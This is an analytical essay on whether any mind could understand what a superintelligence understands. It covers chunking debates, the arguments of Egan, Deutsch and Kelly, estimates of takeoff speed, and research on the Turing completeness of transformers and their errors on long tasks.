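Much of the second round was about chunking, which means combining many details into one concept that a person can handle as a single item. The letters NASAFBICIA are ten items to a child but three to an adult who recognises the agencies. People can keep only a few items in mind at once, so without chunking nobody could follow a long argument. Corbin considered language essential because it lets us name a chunk.

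On 5 October Corbin wrote an imaginary interview with a mathematician who has spent a trillion years on a result that a superintelligence found in 2061. The mathematician says he knows that X implies Y under a huge variety of conditions. When the interviewer asks what X is, he answers that X holds under conditions A, B, C, D and E, and several more that he would have to look up. He could then explain A in the same way, and so on to a depth that no mathematician today could imagine.

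The interviewer asks whether superintelligences know other things that the interviewee could never grasp. The interviewee says they do, but that nobody understands these things either. For example, his superintelligent friends can tell him the weather on an Earth-like planet almost instantly, but only because they simulate it.

Corbin's other example was a chess ending, king, rook and bishop against king and two knights. Computers solve such endings by working backwards from won positions, one move at a time, until they have labelled every possible arrangement of the pieces. The resulting table gives a perfect move for every position but doesn't explain why it works. Corbin said that the pieces move in no apparent pattern for the first two hundred moves or so, and that even a grandmaster sees no progress. (He gave the longest win as 332 moves, though the usual figure is 223.) A superintelligence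 would have the same table as everyone else. It might play the ending instantly, but Corbin saw no reason to say that it understood more.

This risks being circular. If anything a human can't eventually follow automatically counts as something that just works, then Corbin's claim is true by definition and we learn nothing about minds from it. To avoid that, he needed a separate way to decide whether the superintelligence understands the ending. He could have used Sandberg's definition and asked whether the superintelligence can predict, without building a new table, what happens when the rules change slightly.

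Yudkowsky replied within the hour that Corbin had chosen a convenient case, in which everything breaks down into human-sized concepts, and those into smaller human-sized concepts, "turtles all the way down". He proposed a case in which X and Y are each too large for a human to hold in mind, although both are far simpler than the system they describe. A superintelligence might recombine them as easily as we recombine words, while a human could run its program forever without forming either concept.

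He also did not accept that the chess ending has no pattern. He bet that an AI much less capable than a superintelligence would readily find regularities in it, and that humans could understand some but not all of them if the AI explained them.

Yudkowsky then posed a harder case, in which the whole ending is one of a million similar patterns that the superintelligence finds useful, chosen from 300! possibilities (about 3 × 10^614). He argued that a person simulating this by hand would never independently form a single one of those patterns. Even with unlimited time to examine the superintelligence's memory bit by bit, the person would not discover how it saw them. He compared the failure to a stack overflow, in which a program runs out of the memory it uses to keep track of unfinished tasks.

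### Are there concepts too large for us?

Yudkowsky concluded that the systems humans can break into manageable parts are "a tiny subset" of those that have such parts at all. He is probably right if we count every possible system equally. But that count doesn't show how many of the concepts a superintelligence would actually find useful are too large for us, which is what matters. Almost every possible string of digits is random, for example, yet our world follows many laws that can be stated briefly.

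For example, a rule might depend on 233 yes-or-no facts (233 is a number Corbin used for the parts of a concept). If the rule has no structure at all, anyone applying it needs a table with 2^233 rows, which is about 10^70, more than the number of atoms in our galaxy. No superintelligence could store that table, so Corbin would be right that nobody understands the rule.

At the other extreme, the facts might fall into natural groups of seven, and those groups into larger groups of seven. Three levels of grouping would cover 343 facts, so a patient person could learn the rule, and Corbin would be right again. Yudkowsky needs a rule in between, with enough structure for a superintelligence to compress it but no natural parts small enough for a person to grasp.

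We can always break a superintelligence's reasoning into steps small enough for a person to carry out, but the results of those steps may not mean anything to the person. For example, a person can do any single multiplication in a modern neural network with a pencil, but often no one knows what the result represents.

Neither man produced a rule of the in-between kind or showed that none could exist, though Yudkowsky would have had difficulty exhibiting a concept that no human can form. Thought experiments like these are useful for exposing a hidden assumption, here that every large idea can be split into parts small enough for a human to understand, but we can't use them to determine how often the assumption fails.

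In the thread, Charles Hixson got stuck on a concept because he was missing a definition, though his brain was plainly large enough to understand it. Yudkowsky had described the parts of his systems as having "holonic structure". One reader said he had to read the sentence three times, and Hixson reported that without knowing the word "holonic" he found it "unchunkable". Yudkowsky explained that a holonic thing is both a whole made of parts and a part of a larger whole. Hixson asked what the word added, since nearly everything seemed to fit it, and Yudkowsky answered that it was a quicker way to refer to this kind of structure.

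Yudkowsky himself later used an example in which people lack facts rather than brainpower. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) discusses agents whose options we can't fully imagine in advance. In the strong form, we wouldn't recognise the agent's plan as good even if we saw it. He wrote that someone from the eleventh century who was shown a sketch of an air conditioner wouldn't see why it should cool a house, because they wouldn't know the relevant physics. Corbin could accept this, since a good teacher could explain the design to them. For safety, though, being able to understand a plan after years of lessons may hardly matter if we fail to recognise it in time.

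### Does looking it up count?

The weakest part of the case for Corbin's mathematician is that he depends on his notes. Corbin had said that talking to such a person would be like talking to a librarian who could find any intermediate result. A question about the 701st billion years of the project might require a two-million-year search. Corbin thought this was good enough, because in his view all that matters is having checked every step. A child who multiplies 56,144 by 983 on paper doesn't see at a glance that the answer is 55,189,552, and knows only that she checked each step.

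Sandberg thought Corbin's standard for understanding was too weak. He said it was more like knowing where something is written than knowing what is written there, and that when he understood something, he could usually draw inferences from it and use it. The four-colour theorem is a good test of who is right. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. By Corbin's standard, someone who patiently verified every case would understand the theorem, but many mathematicians felt they had learned that it was true without learning why.

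Corbin returned to the problem on 8 October, arguing that if a concept has 233 parts and no intermediate groupings, the superintelligence must also have a list of 233 things. It keeps its list in fast memory, while the human keeps his in a filing cabinet. The superintelligence may feel more in command, but Corbin thought this feeling was separate from understanding. A friend of his had once got an A in calculus but didn't believe he understood it. The two of them decided that the friend lacked a "conviction demon", their name for the feeling that one understands. Corbin wrote that if the human had a strong enough conviction demon, the difference between the two lists would mostly disappear.

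This argument is stronger than it may sound, because a superintelligence that can quickly look up unexplained facts doesn't obviously have insight, and quick access can easily be mistaken for deep understanding. But Corbin conceded in the same message that he wouldn't claim to understand a theorem just because he owned an excellent book about it. It is therefore unclear why the mathematician's notebooks should count when the book doesn't.

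Corbin had agreed that in the Chinese Room, the man and his rulebook might understand Chinese together even though the man does not. By the same reasoning, the mathematician and his notebooks might together understand the superintelligence's result even though the mathematician does not. Unlike the man in the room, the mathematician wrote his pages himself and would have understood each one as he wrote it. But this assumes that the result can be divided into pages that each make sense to a human, which Yudkowsky denied.

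### What remained in dispute

By 8 October the two men agreed that a person can execute a program without understanding it. They also agreed that some problems have no short explanation, though Yudkowsky doubted that the chess ending was one of them. Corbin cited the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who holds that most mathematical truths are true for no particularly good reason.

Part of the remaining disagreement was over the word "understand", whose meaning Corbin himself said might not be clear or agreed. He was inclined to count a list, together with a second list of how its items are related, as understanding, while Yudkowsky wanted the concept to be present in the person's own mind. Using a different word for each meaning could settle this part of the disagreement.

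Corbin and Yudkowsky were also partly discussing different tasks. Corbin now explained that he had always meant understanding a theorem that someone else had proved, and that he was much less certain about creativity. Yudkowsky's prediction about the million patterns was about a person who has to find them "independently", so Corbin could have accepted it without giving up his claim.

Corbin and Yudkowsky still disagreed on a factual question. In Corbin's restatement, Yudkowsky believed that some systems have regularities that a superintelligence could chunk and a human could not. Corbin didn't see why a human with the right lists couldn't eventually understand such systems. He expected that a person could learn everything a superintelligence understood if it were willing to teach them and there were no limit on time or paper. Yudkowsky expected that the person would be unable to learn some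 of it, however good the lessons were.

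## Whether shared universality rules out superintelligence or a fast takeoff

Some people who think that minds differ only in speed and memory conclude that we needn't expect superintelligence, or at least not a fast takeoff. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Humans are universal: given enough time and notes, a person could understand anything that any mind can.
2. No mind can be more than universal.
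3. So a machine can outdo us only in speed and memory.
4. So machines will not become superintelligent, or at least will not leave us behind quickly.

Corbin defended the first three steps in 2002. The first is the universality of understanding, which the theorems about Turing machines don't establish. The second is true by definition. The fourth needs an extra premise, that differences in speed and memory are too small to matter much, so someone could accept the first three steps and still expect a hard takeoff.

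### Egan's threshold

The novelist Greg Egan, a former programmer with a degree in mathematics, argued for the first three steps in the *Aurealis interview* (2009) with the philosopher Russell Blackford. Blackford asked how science has undermined human self-importance since Copernicus. Egan thought there was a limit to how far it could do so, because humans have already crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any being that has mastered abstract reasoning.

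He compared minds to two of his computers, an Amiga 500 from 1988 and an iMac from 2008. If he was willing to swap floppy disks all day, the Amiga could do anything the iMac could except respond to outside events in real time. An Amiga floppy held 880 kilobytes, so matching 2 gigabytes of memory, a common amount for an iMac that year, would take about 2,400 floppies. If the iMac was 10,000 times faster, which is probably an underestimate, the Amiga would need almost three hours to do one second of the iMac's work, not counting the time spent swapping disks.

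Egan suspected that something similar holds for what minds can understand. Billion-year-old aliens might think faster or know more facts, but he expected their thinking to use the same general-purpose tools as ours. He thought that with enough patience and "a very large notebook", we could understand whatever they told us.

The comparison illustrates the claim but doesn't support it, since the Amiga can run the iMac's programs without understanding anything. Later in the interview Egan offered something closer to evidence, saying that "advanced" science mostly consists of fairly simple operations on unfamiliar ideas, and that plenty of card games have more complex rules than tensor calculus, the mathematics Einstein used for general relativity. That may be a fair description of human science, but humans discovered all of that science, so it had to be simple enough for them to handle, and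 its simplicity is little evidence about ideas that no human has been able to find.

Blackford posted the passage on his blog as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), and one reader cited the philosopher Donald Davidson in support. Davidson argued that we would have no grounds for calling something a language if we couldn't translate it into ours. On this view, if the aliens are thinking at all, we can eventually translate their thoughts. But sharing a language doesn't guarantee that we can follow everything said in it. A French ten-year-old speaks the same language as French mathematicians but can't follow their seminars. Egan would say that the child can learn, but the dispute is about whether we could always learn.

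### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch gave a more developed version in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He discusses cases where a small change turns a limited system into one that can do everything systems of its kind can do. In the basic Roman system, for example, the largest symbol is M, for a thousand, so writing a million takes a thousand Ms. With our ten digits, whose values depend on their positions, we can write any whole number. A later system might be more convenient, but it couldn't represent any more whole numbers.

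Deutsch thinks that human minds made a jump of this sort. He calls people "universal explainers" because he thinks they can create any explanation that any being can. An explanation, in his sense, is an account of what exists and how it works, rather than just a prediction. If we fall short of some other intelligence in speed or memory, he argues, computers can supply what we lack. Any other shortfall would mean that part of the world is closed to us in principle, and Deutsch regards believing that as no better than believing in the supernatural.

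This last step doesn't follow, because one physical mind could explain a fact that another can't without either being supernatural. Chimpanzees, for example, can't explain eclipses, even though eclipses are natural events. Deutsch would answer that humans are universal explainers and chimpanzees aren't, but he needed to show that humans are universal. The comparison with numerals is incomplete too. We can prove that our digits cover all the whole numbers because we know exactly what the whole numbers are, but nobody has a definition of all possible explanations that we could check the human mind against.

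Deutsch thinks AI is possible, since his principle about physical systems implies that a computer could do whatever a brain does. But in "Creative Blocks" (2012), he wrote that nobody yet understood how people create explanations. In "Beyond Reward and Punishment" (2019), he argued that a program with this ability would be a person. He has denied that language models can create explanations. At a public event in Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him whether he would change his mind if a future model worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could describe how it chose the problem and solved it. Deutsch said he thought he would.

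We can infer little from Deutsch's argument about what a model can do until the model passes such a test. A machine that isn't a universal explainer might still be far better than people at most kinds of work but very bad at the rest.

### One threshold or several?

Some members of LessWrong, a forum where people often argue about AI, have defended a more definite version of Egan's idea. They think that evolution crossed a threshold somewhere between honeybees and humans, when brains became able to learn anything with the help of language, mathematics and other symbols, and that there is no higher threshold to cross. On this view, a superintelligence would be like a very clever person with a fast brain and an enormous working memory.

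A reader of Blackford's blog objected that earthworms have neurons and sensors too, so by the same argument they should be able to understand us. Defenders of the threshold reply that we can teach a teenager, but not an earthworm, to follow the rules of a Turing machine.

Differences between people are a problem for this reply. Some adults never master decimals despite years of school, and very few people master quantum field theory. Defenders of the reply may say that the threshold is sharp, that nearly everyone is above it, and that those who fail lack time, interest or good teaching. That's hard to test, because nobody has had unlimited amounts of any of these. If they instead allow that the ability comes in degrees, it's unclear why the degrees should stop at the cleverest human so far.

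Bostrom accepts part of the universality argument. He doesn't suppose that minds with vastly greater capacities than ours would do anything uncomputable, or have concepts that no finite set of sentences in our language could express. But he thinks we may lack the brainpower to form a realistic idea of what they would think and care about, just as chimpanzees can't grasp human philosophy or the complexities of human society. Our brains are also too limited to visualise a 200-dimensional sphere, or to read every book in the Library of Congress and remember it all.

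The library example is about time and memory, which Egan had already allowed for. The sphere is more interesting because people know a lot about it without being able to picture it. Shrinking the radius of a solid 200-dimensional ball by 1% reduces its volume to 0.99^200 of what it was, or about 13%, so about 87% of the volume lies in the outermost 1% of the radius. A student can follow this in a minute without a mental image. A mind that could picture the ball might still notice things we would never think to calculate, so the example makes it plausible that such a mind would discover more than we would. It gives less reason to think that we couldn't follow those discoveries once someone explained them.

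Bostrom also suggests that philosophers may have failed to agree on the big questions because humans aren't clever enough to answer them. That may be true, but philosophers would also fail to agree if the questions were confused, or too hard for any mind. We don't have a good way to tell these possibilities apart using only human minds.

### Can speed make up for worse thinking?

In a note to his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom grants that humans could in principle carry out any algorithm, but he still treats quality superintelligence as distinct from speed superintelligence. If a person can run the same algorithms as a superintelligence, only more slowly, the difference in quality may seem to be just a difference in speed.

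Chess gives a rough idea of how better software compares with faster hardware. A commenter on *Interview with Greg Egan* pointed out that the program Rybka plays about 400 rating points better than Chessmaster on the same hardware. At that difference, Rybka should score about 91% against Chessmaster. A common rule of thumb is that doubling a program's speed adds 50 to 70 points, so Chessmaster would need a computer about 50 to 250 times faster to catch up.

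On other problems, no realistic amount of speed would be enough. Suppose we have to split 100 people into two groups so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are separated. There are about 6 × 10^29 ways to do it, and a machine that checked 10^15 of them a second would need 20 million years. For a long time, no known fast method could guarantee separating much more than half as many pairs as the best split does. In the mid-1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method that guarantees almost 88% on average and runs quickly on an ordinary laptop.

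A better method is therefore worth more speed on some tasks than others, from almost nothing to an astronomical amount. A clerk with a pencil could follow Goemans and Williamson's method if somebody gave it to him, but he might not be able to find it himself. A monkey with an infinitely fast computer would know that it wanted bananas, but it couldn't write a program to get them. We would do much better than the monkey, but being able to run any algorithm doesn't mean we could think of it. So the distinction between quality and speed is useful even if humans are universal.

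Humans also make mistakes, but we can still be universal machines because we can make errors rarer by repeating the work. If a clerk gets 5% of his steps wrong, three clerks who work independently and go with the majority will get about 0.7% wrong, and five will get about 0.1% wrong. But a mind that made few mistakes to begin with would have a large advantage. If a plan has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them can ruin it, a 5% error rate per step gives it a 0.6% chance of success, while a 0.1% error rate gives it a 90% chance. A machine that thought exactly as we do, only more carefully, could carry out plans that we couldn't sensibly attempt.

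### Kelly's denial that human minds are general

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejects the first premise in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). In his view, human thinking is a very specific kind that evolved to keep one species alive, and it occupies a small part of a large space of possible minds. Squirrels can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do. Kelly also thinks minds face engineering trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist.

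If Kelly is right, other minds might think in ways that we can't. He expects this and considers it the main benefit of AI. But he calls such minds "extra-human" rather than superhuman, because he expects each to be better than us at some things and worse at others.

Kelly confuses being able to do everything with being the best at everything. A general-purpose processor is universal even though it is slower at graphics than a graphics chip. A general mind can also use specialised tools. A person with a map and a pencil can keep track of several thousand acorns, and one AI system could hand each task to whichever of its programs did it best. Kelly is right that no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, but a factory owner can buy different machines for different tasks.

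Kelly is more convincing when he points out that two systems that can compute the same things may not do so at the same speed. Egan made the same exception for his Amiga. Kelly infers that only something like living tissue can think in a very human way. This doesn't follow, since a different material might do the same computations faster rather than slower.

Kelly also asks why we assume the limit of intelligence is far above us, when humans might already have reached it. Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, gives reasons to doubt that we have. The width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a shortage of energy all limited the size of the human brain, and our ancestors gained nothing from being good at algebraic number theory. He describes superintelligence as a mind that exceeds von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded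 an average person.

Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, compared superintelligence to the superpowers in comics, which anyone can imagine but don't correspond to any real mechanism. Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said much the same about a single device that plays music, keeps a calendar and does difficult calculations. We now have that device because computers are universal. The reply shows that people have been wrong to dismiss a machine because its description combined too many abilities, though it doesn't show that superintelligence will be built.

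### From equal minds to takeoff speed

In the *Aurealis* interview, Egan didn't use universality to rule out a fast takeoff. He said that an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself to become cleverer doesn't obviously violate the laws of physics or logic. He criticized people who had convinced themselves that this was overwhelmingly likely, and said they were "waving their hands at close to the speed of light".

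Egan also thought that if people could upload their minds cheaply in ten years' time, the social and political upheaval could easily make a century of ordinary bloodshed "look like a walk in the park". Uploads would be human minds, so he evidently thought that minds of our own kind could be very dangerous if they arrived too suddenly.

In 2011, LessWrong members discussed Egan's scepticism in *What To Do*, a thread about an essay by the mathematician John Baez. One commenter granted, for the sake of argument, that no mind is fundamentally better than ours, but argued that AIs could still be millions of times faster than people, multiply rapidly by copying, coordinate better than any human group, and match the best existing human, animal or machine in each field. The commenter didn't see how even extreme confidence that quality superintelligence is impossible could rule out an explosion in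 AI capabilities, and added that human science has already produced decisive technological gaps between people with the same kind of brain.

Egan's own fiction, as another participant noted, contains civilisations that are inaccessible to others simply because they compute at a different speed.

Copying also saves training. If a human researcher needs 25 years of upbringing and education, 1,000 researchers need 25,000 years in total. Developers have to train an AI researcher only once, and can then run as many copies as they have computers for.

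### A thousand copies at a hundred times human speed

Suppose a company has an AI exactly as good at research as one capable human, and runs 1,000 copies of it at 100 times human speed. In a year, the copies do 100,000 researcher-years of thinking without ever having a thought that a human couldn't have.

How much research the copies finish depends on how long they have to wait for the physical world. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Faster thinking doesn't make cells grow faster, and physicists who were 1,000 times smarter would still need a particle collider. The effect is easy to calculate for a project that would take a human researcher ten years, if the thinking runs 100 times faster and the waiting doesn't speed up. The last column assumes each copy works on one project at a time.

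| Share of the ten years spent waiting | Time the AI needs | Speed-up | Human researcher-years of work that 1,000 copies finish per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 weeks | 100 times | 100,000 |
| 1% | 10 weeks | 50 times | 50,000 |
| 20% | 2.1 years | 4.8 times | 4,800 |
| 50% | 5.05 years | 2 times | 2,000 |

Even a small share of waiting removes most of the speed advantage. The copies could start other projects while they wait, but they would need a great many laboratories. In the bottom row, a copy needs 0.05 years of thinking per project, so 1,000 copies could start 20,000 projects a year. They would eventually have 100,000 experiments running at once, and the first results would still take five years.

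Many AI research experiments consist of running programs, so faster computers can speed them up. But the copies would have to share those computers with their experiments. They might also have the same blind spots, in which case the thousandth copy would add much less than the second. The example therefore gives an upper limit on the work done, but doesn't show how much AI would improve as a result.

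Recent forecasts rely on the same two advantages. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes a world in which the number of outstanding AI researchers quickly rises from 10,000 to 10 million or more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years.

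If "a few years" means four, an AI thinking at 100 times human speed could do 97 years of thinking in about one year, leaving three for everything else. So the longest chain of experiments in that century, each depending on the result of the one before, could include only about three years of unavoidable waiting, or four if thinking took no time at all. That seems far too little for medicine, where a single trial can take longer, but it might be enough for software. An AI could therefore far surpass people in some fields while still waiting for results in others.

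On Deutsch's view, people could augment their own thinking with whatever speed and memory the machines have. One participant in *What To Do* complained that Egan's confidence rested on a similar assumption, that people would always have non-conscious software tools good enough to keep up with any AI. Such tools would help, but an AI can move to a faster computer within minutes, while a person who buys one still reads its output at the same speed as before. If an oversight committee met once a week, an AI running at 100 times human speed would have nearly two years of its own time between meetings.

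## Proofs and tests of whether language models are universal computers

Since 2023, researchers have got language models to follow the rules of a Turing machine, which a teenager can learn to do but an earthworm can't. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. Most current models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

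A transformer computes each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers of arithmetic. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the calculation for one token use the results for others. The model then adds the new token to the text and repeats the process. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The model uses text roughly as Turing's clerk uses paper, so whether it counts as universal depends on how much text we allow it.

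### Proofs with unlimited precision

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) that transformers are Turing complete, which means that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that performs the same computation. The numbers inside their transformers can have as many digits as the calculation requires, so the transformers need no external memory.

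Real models round their numbers, often to 16 bits. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, so it can't give each token in a 100,000-token text a unique position number. Transformers need position information. Pérez and colleagues showed that without it, a transformer can determine whether a string has more a's than b's, but not whether it has an even number of a's.

The proof also relies on "hard" attention, which takes information only from the tokens that match best. Real models use "softmax" attention, which gives every token at least a little weight, and in a very long text these small weights can add up and outweigh the one token that matters. The proof shows only that suitable settings for the network exist, and training might never find them.

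### What written steps add

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much computational power these steps add. A transformer that answers immediately uses the same number of layers regardless of the problem's length, which restricts it to a fairly small class of problems.

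*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses rearrangements of five objects as an example of what written steps make possible. The task is like finding the final order of five cups after following a long list of instructions for rearranging them. Computer scientists widely believe, though nobody has proved, that no fixed number of layers is enough for a model to do this for lists of every length without writing down steps. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each instruction, each new line requires only one rearrangement.

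The gain depends on the number of steps. For a problem a million symbols long, a logarithmic number of steps is about 20, which adds little. A linear number, about a million, lets a transformer imitate any machine with a fixed amount of memory. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the problem's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve within the same kind of limit. Full universality requires removing the limit on steps.

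### A language model runs a universal machine

These proofs concern networks that nobody has trained. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a model Google had already trained, to an external memory. He then used the combined system to run U15,2, a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols.

Suppose the machine is in state A and scanning square 42, which holds a 0. A simple outside program fetches the prompt for state A and inserts the 0. The prompt contains some solved examples, followed in effect by a rule that the result is "write 0, move right, go to state B" unless 0 equals 1, in which case the result is "write 1, move right, go to state A". The model has to state the result and correctly picks the first, so the outside program writes 0 in square 42, changes the position to 43 and fetches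 the prompt for state B.

U15,2 has 30 combinations of state and symbol, but state F does the same thing whichever symbol it scans, so Schuurmans had only 29 cases to check. The model got them all right. Because he had set it to always choose its most likely token, its answers were repeatable, and it would also get these cases right at every later step. With unlimited memory, the combined system could therefore run any program.

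The model only has to work out whether a digit equals 1 and copy the matching line. Even so, Schuurmans called the behaviour "brittle", reported that some other models failed, and couldn't get reliable answers when he phrased the rules as "if, then, else". The outside program did only simple pattern matching, which isn't universal by itself, but it still carried out part of the computation.

### Doing it with text alone

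*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) removed the separate memory. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, keeps the whole tape in its text. At each step it receives a fixed list of rules and a window of two neighbouring symbols from the text. Its reply is added to the end of the text, and the window moves forward by one symbol. Symbols that the window has passed no longer matter, so we can treat them as deleted.

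As a simplified example of how this imitates a Turing machine, suppose the text is P Q R* S, where the star marks the scanned square.

- The model receives P and Q, and writes P at the end.
- It receives Q and R*. The star is on the right-hand symbol, so it writes Q*.
- It receives R* and S, and writes R without the star.
- It receives S and P, and writes S.

The remaining text is P Q* R S, so the star has moved one place to the left. Moving it to the right is much harder, because the model rewrites the left-hand symbol in each pair without access to the symbol before it. The researchers solved this by sending several markers repeatedly around the text until one of them stops in the right place.

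The full system simulates U15,2 with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols, and Gemini applied every rule correctly. Only 16 of the rules write two symbols instead of one. Without them, the text could not grow, so the system would not be universal.

Computing this way is extremely slow. According to the formulas in the proof, if the text has 100 symbols, one move to the left takes 200 replies from the model and one move to the right takes 980,400. At 100 replies a second, one move to the right would take about 2.7 hours.

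Schuurmans and colleagues also proved that a "4-gram" model, a lookup table that gives the next symbol based on at most the previous three, can run any Turing machine by the same procedure. Being able to run any program therefore can't explain why Gemini is more capable than a table, or why a person is more capable than Gemini.

This weakens the case for universality of understanding, at least where it rests on our ability to follow a Turing machine's rules. A teenager can learn the rules from a teacher, whereas a programmer has to fill in the table. But that difference doesn't restore the case, because it concerns learning, which the theorems about Turing machines don't cover.

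### Proofs with more realistic assumptions

Most work since then has tried to bring the proofs closer to real models. *Ask, and it shall be given*, a 2024 paper on prompting, describes a single transformer that can compute any computable function if the prompt contains the right program, much as Turing's universal machine reads a description of another machine from its tape. The proof still assumes hard attention and an unlimited context window.

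In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) proved that transformers can be universal computers without using ever more precise numbers. They also proved that the context window has to grow only with the memory a task needs, whereas earlier proofs had suggested that it must grow with the time the task takes. For example, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes over a million moves, but the positions of all 20 disks fit on one line.

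Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) replaced hard attention with softmax in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, but the number of tokens grows exponentially with the number of steps in the original computation. If it doubled with every step, 100 steps would require about 10^30 tokens.

In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) proved that transformers can be universal computers even with both softmax and heavy rounding, if the model grows slowly with the length of the text. They calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens, so rounding hardly matters in practice, although a fixed model would still fail on long enough texts.

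They then trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by a standard search method. Models that periodically replaced their working with a short summary reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept all their working failed once the text grew too long. Making those models larger helped, as the proof had suggested, but doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. The researchers warn that training may not teach a transformer a procedure, even one it can represent.

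Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single fixed transformer can't do arithmetic on expressions of every length if it rounds its numbers and marks positions in a standard way, because the position marks eventually repeat. This result is compatible with Li and Wang's proof because the two papers make different assumptions about positions and the context window.

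A second argument applies even with unlimited precision. Changing one digit in a long sum changes the answer, but Qiao and colleagues proved that the effect of changing one token on the transformer's output shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. For a text of n tokens and a model with L layers, the effect is at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. With 32 layers, a typical number for a small model, that fraction doesn't fall below 1 until the text has about 10^68 tokens. So the theorem rules out strict universality for a model that must choose its tokens by a clear margin, but it implies almost nothing about texts that anyone will ever write.

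They also proved that an agent, here a program that calls a transformer repeatedly, is universal if it keeps its working in a separate memory. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) likewise connects a model's power to context management, which means deciding what text the model receives next. Whether "a language model" is universal thus depends on what we count as part of it, as with the man in the Chinese Room and his rulebook.

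### How errors add up

All these proofs assume that the model follows its rules without mistakes. If a model has an independent 99.9% chance of getting each step right and can't correct its mistakes, its chance of getting 1,000 steps right in a row is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 moves for 10 disks and 1,048,575 for 20. A model needs an error rate of about one in ten million per move to have a 90% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle perfectly.

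Small improvements in per-step reliability can therefore matter a great deal. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect run falls to half after 69 steps. At 99.9% it takes 693 steps, and at 99.99% it takes 6,931. An improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% would be barely visible on a test of single steps, yet it lets the model carry out procedures ten times as long.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 paper on long tasks, is named after this effect. The researchers gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. They found that a model became more likely to make mistakes once its text contained earlier ones, though models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided this.

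### Puzzles and a dispute about what they measure

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles whose size they could increase. They compared reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, with similar models that don't (for example, DeepSeek's R1 with V3). The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. Supplying the solution method in the prompt did not prevent the collapse. This poses a problem for the view that the models are universal computers, if a universal computer should run whatever program it receives.

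*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, a reply from the same month, objected that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out long answers. (One of its authors credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) Models can produce only a limited amount of text, and some of the puzzles had no solution, so no answer to them could have scored. The number of moves is also a poor measure of difficulty. Swapping two rows of ten checkers takes 120 moves and a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023, but the Tower can be solved with a very simple rule: move the smallest disk one peg along in the same direction on every other move, and in between make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk.

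The objection about unsolvable puzzles is clearly right, but the output limit can't explain all the failures. According to *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), models usually solved the Tower of Hanoi with up to five or six disks, and then their success rate fell to zero. Seven disks take 127 moves, so at perhaps ten tokens a move the answer needs only about 1,300 tokens, and the models could write many times that.

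Independent errors don't explain such a sudden fall either. A model that solves six disks 90% of the time would, at the same error rate per move, solve seven about 81% of the time and ten about 18% of the time. The models must have made more errors per move on longer puzzles, or stopped following the procedure. However, much stronger models have replaced these ones from early 2025, so the six-disk figure is out of date.

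The agent experiment by Qiao and colleagues is more recent but used fairly small models. They wrote 1,300 arithmetic problems with 1 to 30 operations each. In one version, a single model had to solve each problem in one reply, with as much written reasoning as would fit. In the agent version, a model repeatedly picked the next operation, calculated it and used a simple tool to put the result back into the expression. For example, 2 + 2 × (5 − 1) + 3 became 2 + 2 × 4 + 3.

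On problems with 30 operations, the agent's accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3 8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. Across all problems, GLM's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. Its mathematical mistakes fell from 341 to 126, but failures such as badly formatted or cut-off replies rose from 11 to 90. The agent sometimes did worse on short problems because every extra call to the model was another chance to fail.

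### A million moves without a mistake

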